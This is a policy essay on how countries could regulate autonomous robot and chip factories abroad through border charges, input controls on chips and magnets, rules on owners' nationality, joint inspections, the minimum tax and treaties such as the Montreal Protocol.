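The EU's carbon border charge applies to imported steel but not to most machines made from it, so a manufacturer can avoid the charge by assembling the machine abroad. *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026) reports that, to address this, negotiators agreed on 1 December to add 417 products from 2028. This would raise the value of covered imports from about €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The deal still needs formal adoption, and it would let the EU exempt goods temporarily in an emergency.

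The charge does not help European producers when they sell abroad (Bruegel, *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy*, 2026). A German steelmaker selling to India pays the European carbon price while its competitors there do not. The economists Christoph Böhringer and Knut Einar Rosendahl warn that steelmakers who export a lot may lose protection as the charge replaces free permits, according to Haas's account of their report in *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances* (2026). Inspections required for sale in a strict country would likewise protect domestic robot makers from unregulated rivals in their home market but not abroad.

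Models suggest that the direct effects are small. Dolphin (2026) estimates that the charge adds 0.1% to the value of EU imports on average, and Rocchi's *Carbon Borders and Global Signals* finds that it cuts emissions by about 0.2%. It could have a much larger effect by giving other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since their exporters would then pay less at the EU border. Down To Earth's *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders* reports a model in which this response increases the global emissions cuts from EU climate policy by 73%. That figure depends heavily on assumptions about how governments would respond, but it suggests that a border charge is most useful for getting other countries to regulate their own plants.

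### Chips, chip-making machines and robot parts

A country that controls an input a factory needs can influence the factory even if it never buys the output. This works best when the input's suppliers are few and hard to replace.

| Input | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Most advanced chips | TSMC, in Taiwan, about nine tenths |
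| Fast memory for AI chips | Three companies in South Korea and the United States |
| Precision gears for large robot joints | Nabtesco, in Japan, historically about 60% |
| Rare-earth magnets for motors | China, about nine tenths |

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected data on data-centre projects outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*. Every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs. Because of this dependence, Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the American chip rule of November 2026.

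China showed in 2025 how quickly a control on robot parts could work. In April it began to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week. Exports recovered after China and the United States held trade talks. Robots need similar magnets in their joints, which gives China more influence over robot production than any other country has. China is also one of the most likely places for robot factories to be built. If it hosted them, other countries would have to rely mainly on chip controls.

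Controls on an input weaken as the buyer learns to make it. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Chinese companies have used older machines to make fairly advanced chips at a higher cost. By 2025, a Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype of the newer kind of machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Gears and magnets would probably be easier to replace, because companies in several countries already know how to make them.

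Stockpiles help surprisingly little if industry grows fast. Suppose a robot industry uses K chips and doubles every year. It needs another K chips in the first year and 2K in the second, so a stockpile of S chips lasts

log₂(1 + S/K) years

A stockpile of three times current use lasts two years, and one of ten times current use lasts about three and a half. But factories already running would keep their chips, so a control imposed late stops growth but gives no one power over what the industry can already do.

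### Companies that operate plants abroad

Under the nationality principle, international law lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues asked how much of the world's computing this principle might let the United States regulate. They searched public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing or planned data-centre projects in 123 countries.

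American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of their total investment value, and 56% of the value of AI projects. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, though information about projects in China is scarce. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If investment is a fair proxy for capacity, the share that the United States could claim to regulate is

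0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

This is a rough figure. No operator could be identified for 36% of the investment, so the American share could be too low, while the missing Chinese data could make it too high. The data also predate the largest Gulf projects. Even so, Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators may be the most far-reaching way for the United States to influence AI abroad after its chip controls. Unlike a new export control, a rule on operators can apply to chips already in place.

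A home state could require these companies to keep records of who uses their computers, check what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. It can already demand some of the data they store abroad. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company refused. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, so Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it.

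Restrictions on a country's own people can work even faster. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence, and within days American equipment makers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chip maker. Yangtze Memory survived and came to rely more on Chinese equipment. An autonomous factory would have few foreign staff to withdraw, but if an American company ran the factory's AI from the United States, the government could order the company to cut the factory off.

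A legal claim doesn't guarantee control, because the host country can forbid the company by law to comply. It can also take the plant, as Russia did in 2023 when it seized control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. Owners can also change nationality, as Burger King did in 2014 when it moved its legal home to Canada by merging with a Canadian coffee chain. American tax law still treats a relocated company as American if its old shareholders keep at least 80% of it. A safety law could copy that test, but the test would not help if the owner sold the factory outright.

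### Port inspections and the minimum tax

Countries that agree on a rule can enforce it together. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil. Fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, and more countries, including Canada, joined later. Their inspectors apply the main safety treaties to every ship that calls at their ports, even if the country where it is registered never signed them. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ban one that repeatedly fails inspection. An owner who needs European ports therefore gains much less from registering a ship in a country with lax rules.

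The share of these inspections that ended in detention fell from over 9% in 2000 to about 4% in 2023. Since 2011 inspectors have concentrated more on risky ships, which should have pushed the rate up, so the improvement is probably real. But the system depends on ships coming to the inspectors, and much of the shadow fleet carries Russian oil past European coasts to ports in Asia. Foreign factories never come to the inspectors, so an agreement on robot factories would need either inspectors who could travel to them or a border rule on the robots the factories sell.

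The global minimum tax solves a similar problem without inspections. It applies to multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, the parent company's country can collect the missing 10%, or €10 million. If that country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country gains nothing by keeping its rate down, so it may as well collect the money itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% rate for large multinationals in 2025.

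The tax would be weaker for autonomous industry because it partly exempts real activity. From 2033 a group can exclude profit equal to 5% of its payroll and 5% of the value of its buildings and machines. Suppose a robot factory with €1 billion of equipment earns €100 million in a country with no tax. The exclusion covers €50 million, so the group owes 15% of the other €50 million, an effective rate of 7.5%. A shell company with the same profit would pay the full 15%.

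In January 2026, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, American groups won an exemption from the two minimum tax charges that let one country tax profits earned in another. Host countries can still collect the minimum tax on local profits. A country that owned most of the robot factories could put the same pressure on a safety agreement if it objected to the rules.

### Factories at sea and in orbit

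Production moved offshore would still fall under some country's law. A country's law applies fully within 12 nautical miles of its coast, and the country has exclusive jurisdiction over industrial platforms out to 200. Further out, a floating factory registered as a ship would be under the law of its flag state, and the owner could choose a permissive registry, as shipowners do. The factory would still need to bring in parts and sell its output through some country's ports.

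A satellite in orbit is subject to the law of the country that registers it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. The country that launches an object remains liable for the damage it causes on the ground. In early 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Few countries can launch on that scale, so a company would find it harder to choose a lax launch site than a lax flag.

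### Which harms cross borders?

A foreign factory can be dangerous without endangering other countries. In 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people, nearly all of them in the city. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. Victims sued in the United States, but in 1986 a judge sent the case to India, where Union Carbide settled for $470 million. The United States could have held Union Carbide to a higher standard, but its own citizens were not at risk, so it had little political reason to.

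Other harms reach people who have no connection with the factory, and the type of harm determines which rules can help.

| Harm | Who suffers | Most useful outside rules |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion or leak at a plant | Mainly the host's residents | Owner rules |
| Unsafe robot sold abroad | The buyer's country | Market-access rules on the product |
| Greenhouse gases | Everyone | Border charges and joint rules |
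| AI system that its developer can't control | Potentially everyone | Input controls and joint rules |
| Weapons made in large numbers | Rival states | Input controls and joint rules |

Market-access rules are nearly useless against the last two. A country can refuse to buy a foreign AI system, but this won't stop the system from attacking its computer networks. And a state that builds a million armed drones for its own army doesn't need an export licence from anyone else. These are also the cases in which a single lax jurisdiction could endanger every strict one. If only local accidents were at stake, moving a few factories would mainly be a problem for the host country, whose government would be best placed to deal with it.

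### An industrial base that needs nobody else

The hardest place to regulate from outside would be one that sold little abroad, made its own chips and robots, and had the full support of its government. Such a place would probably depend on foreign suppliers at first. Around 1930 the Soviet Union bought machines, designs and training from Western companies, and the American architect Albert Kahn's firm designed more than 500 Soviet factories in about three years. By the late 1930s Soviet industry made most of its own machinery. A modern government could do the same with robots, and outsiders would lose their influence in stages.

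Other countries' territorial rules would never apply. Owner rules would probably fail next, perhaps within months, because the host government could take over foreign-owned plants or require local owners. Market-access rules would weaken more slowly. Suppose the host makes $100 billion of goods a year and sells $40 billion to strict countries. An import ban would cut its sales by 40%. If output doubled every year while those exports stayed the same, a ban after five years would affect about 1% of output.

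Input controls would probably last longest, because advanced chips are hard to make. China has spent years and a great deal of money trying to replace foreign chip-making machines, and its AI chips still lag well behind American ones. AI that could do engineering research might make this process much shorter. Once the host country could make good enough chips in large numbers, outsiders would be left with diplomacy, sanctions and the threat of force.

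Joint rules depend on the host's consent, so they could fail at any point. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. The less a host needs foreign customers and suppliers, the more easily it can leave an agreement. A treaty signed early would therefore need to give members something they couldn't quickly make for themselves, such as a steady supply of chips.

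The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer restricted members' trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the main chemicals almost ended. When some factories in eastern China secretly resumed production after 2012, monitoring stations detected the emissions, which later fell. Autonomous industry would be harder to regulate this way. A handful of companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and no country expected to become far richer than the others by refusing to join.

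For robot factories, the suppliers of advanced chips and chip-making machines could agree to sell only to countries that admit inspectors. The United States has already attached security and reporting conditions to chip sales to the Gulf states. Engineers could also design chips to stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed a licence. This would give the supplier some influence over factories already running, although a determined government might learn to disable the licence check.

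Timing would matter more than the exact conditions. If a host's industrial capacity doubled every year, suppliers who waited four years to impose conditions would be bargaining with a host that had 16 times the capacity and was much closer to making its own chips.
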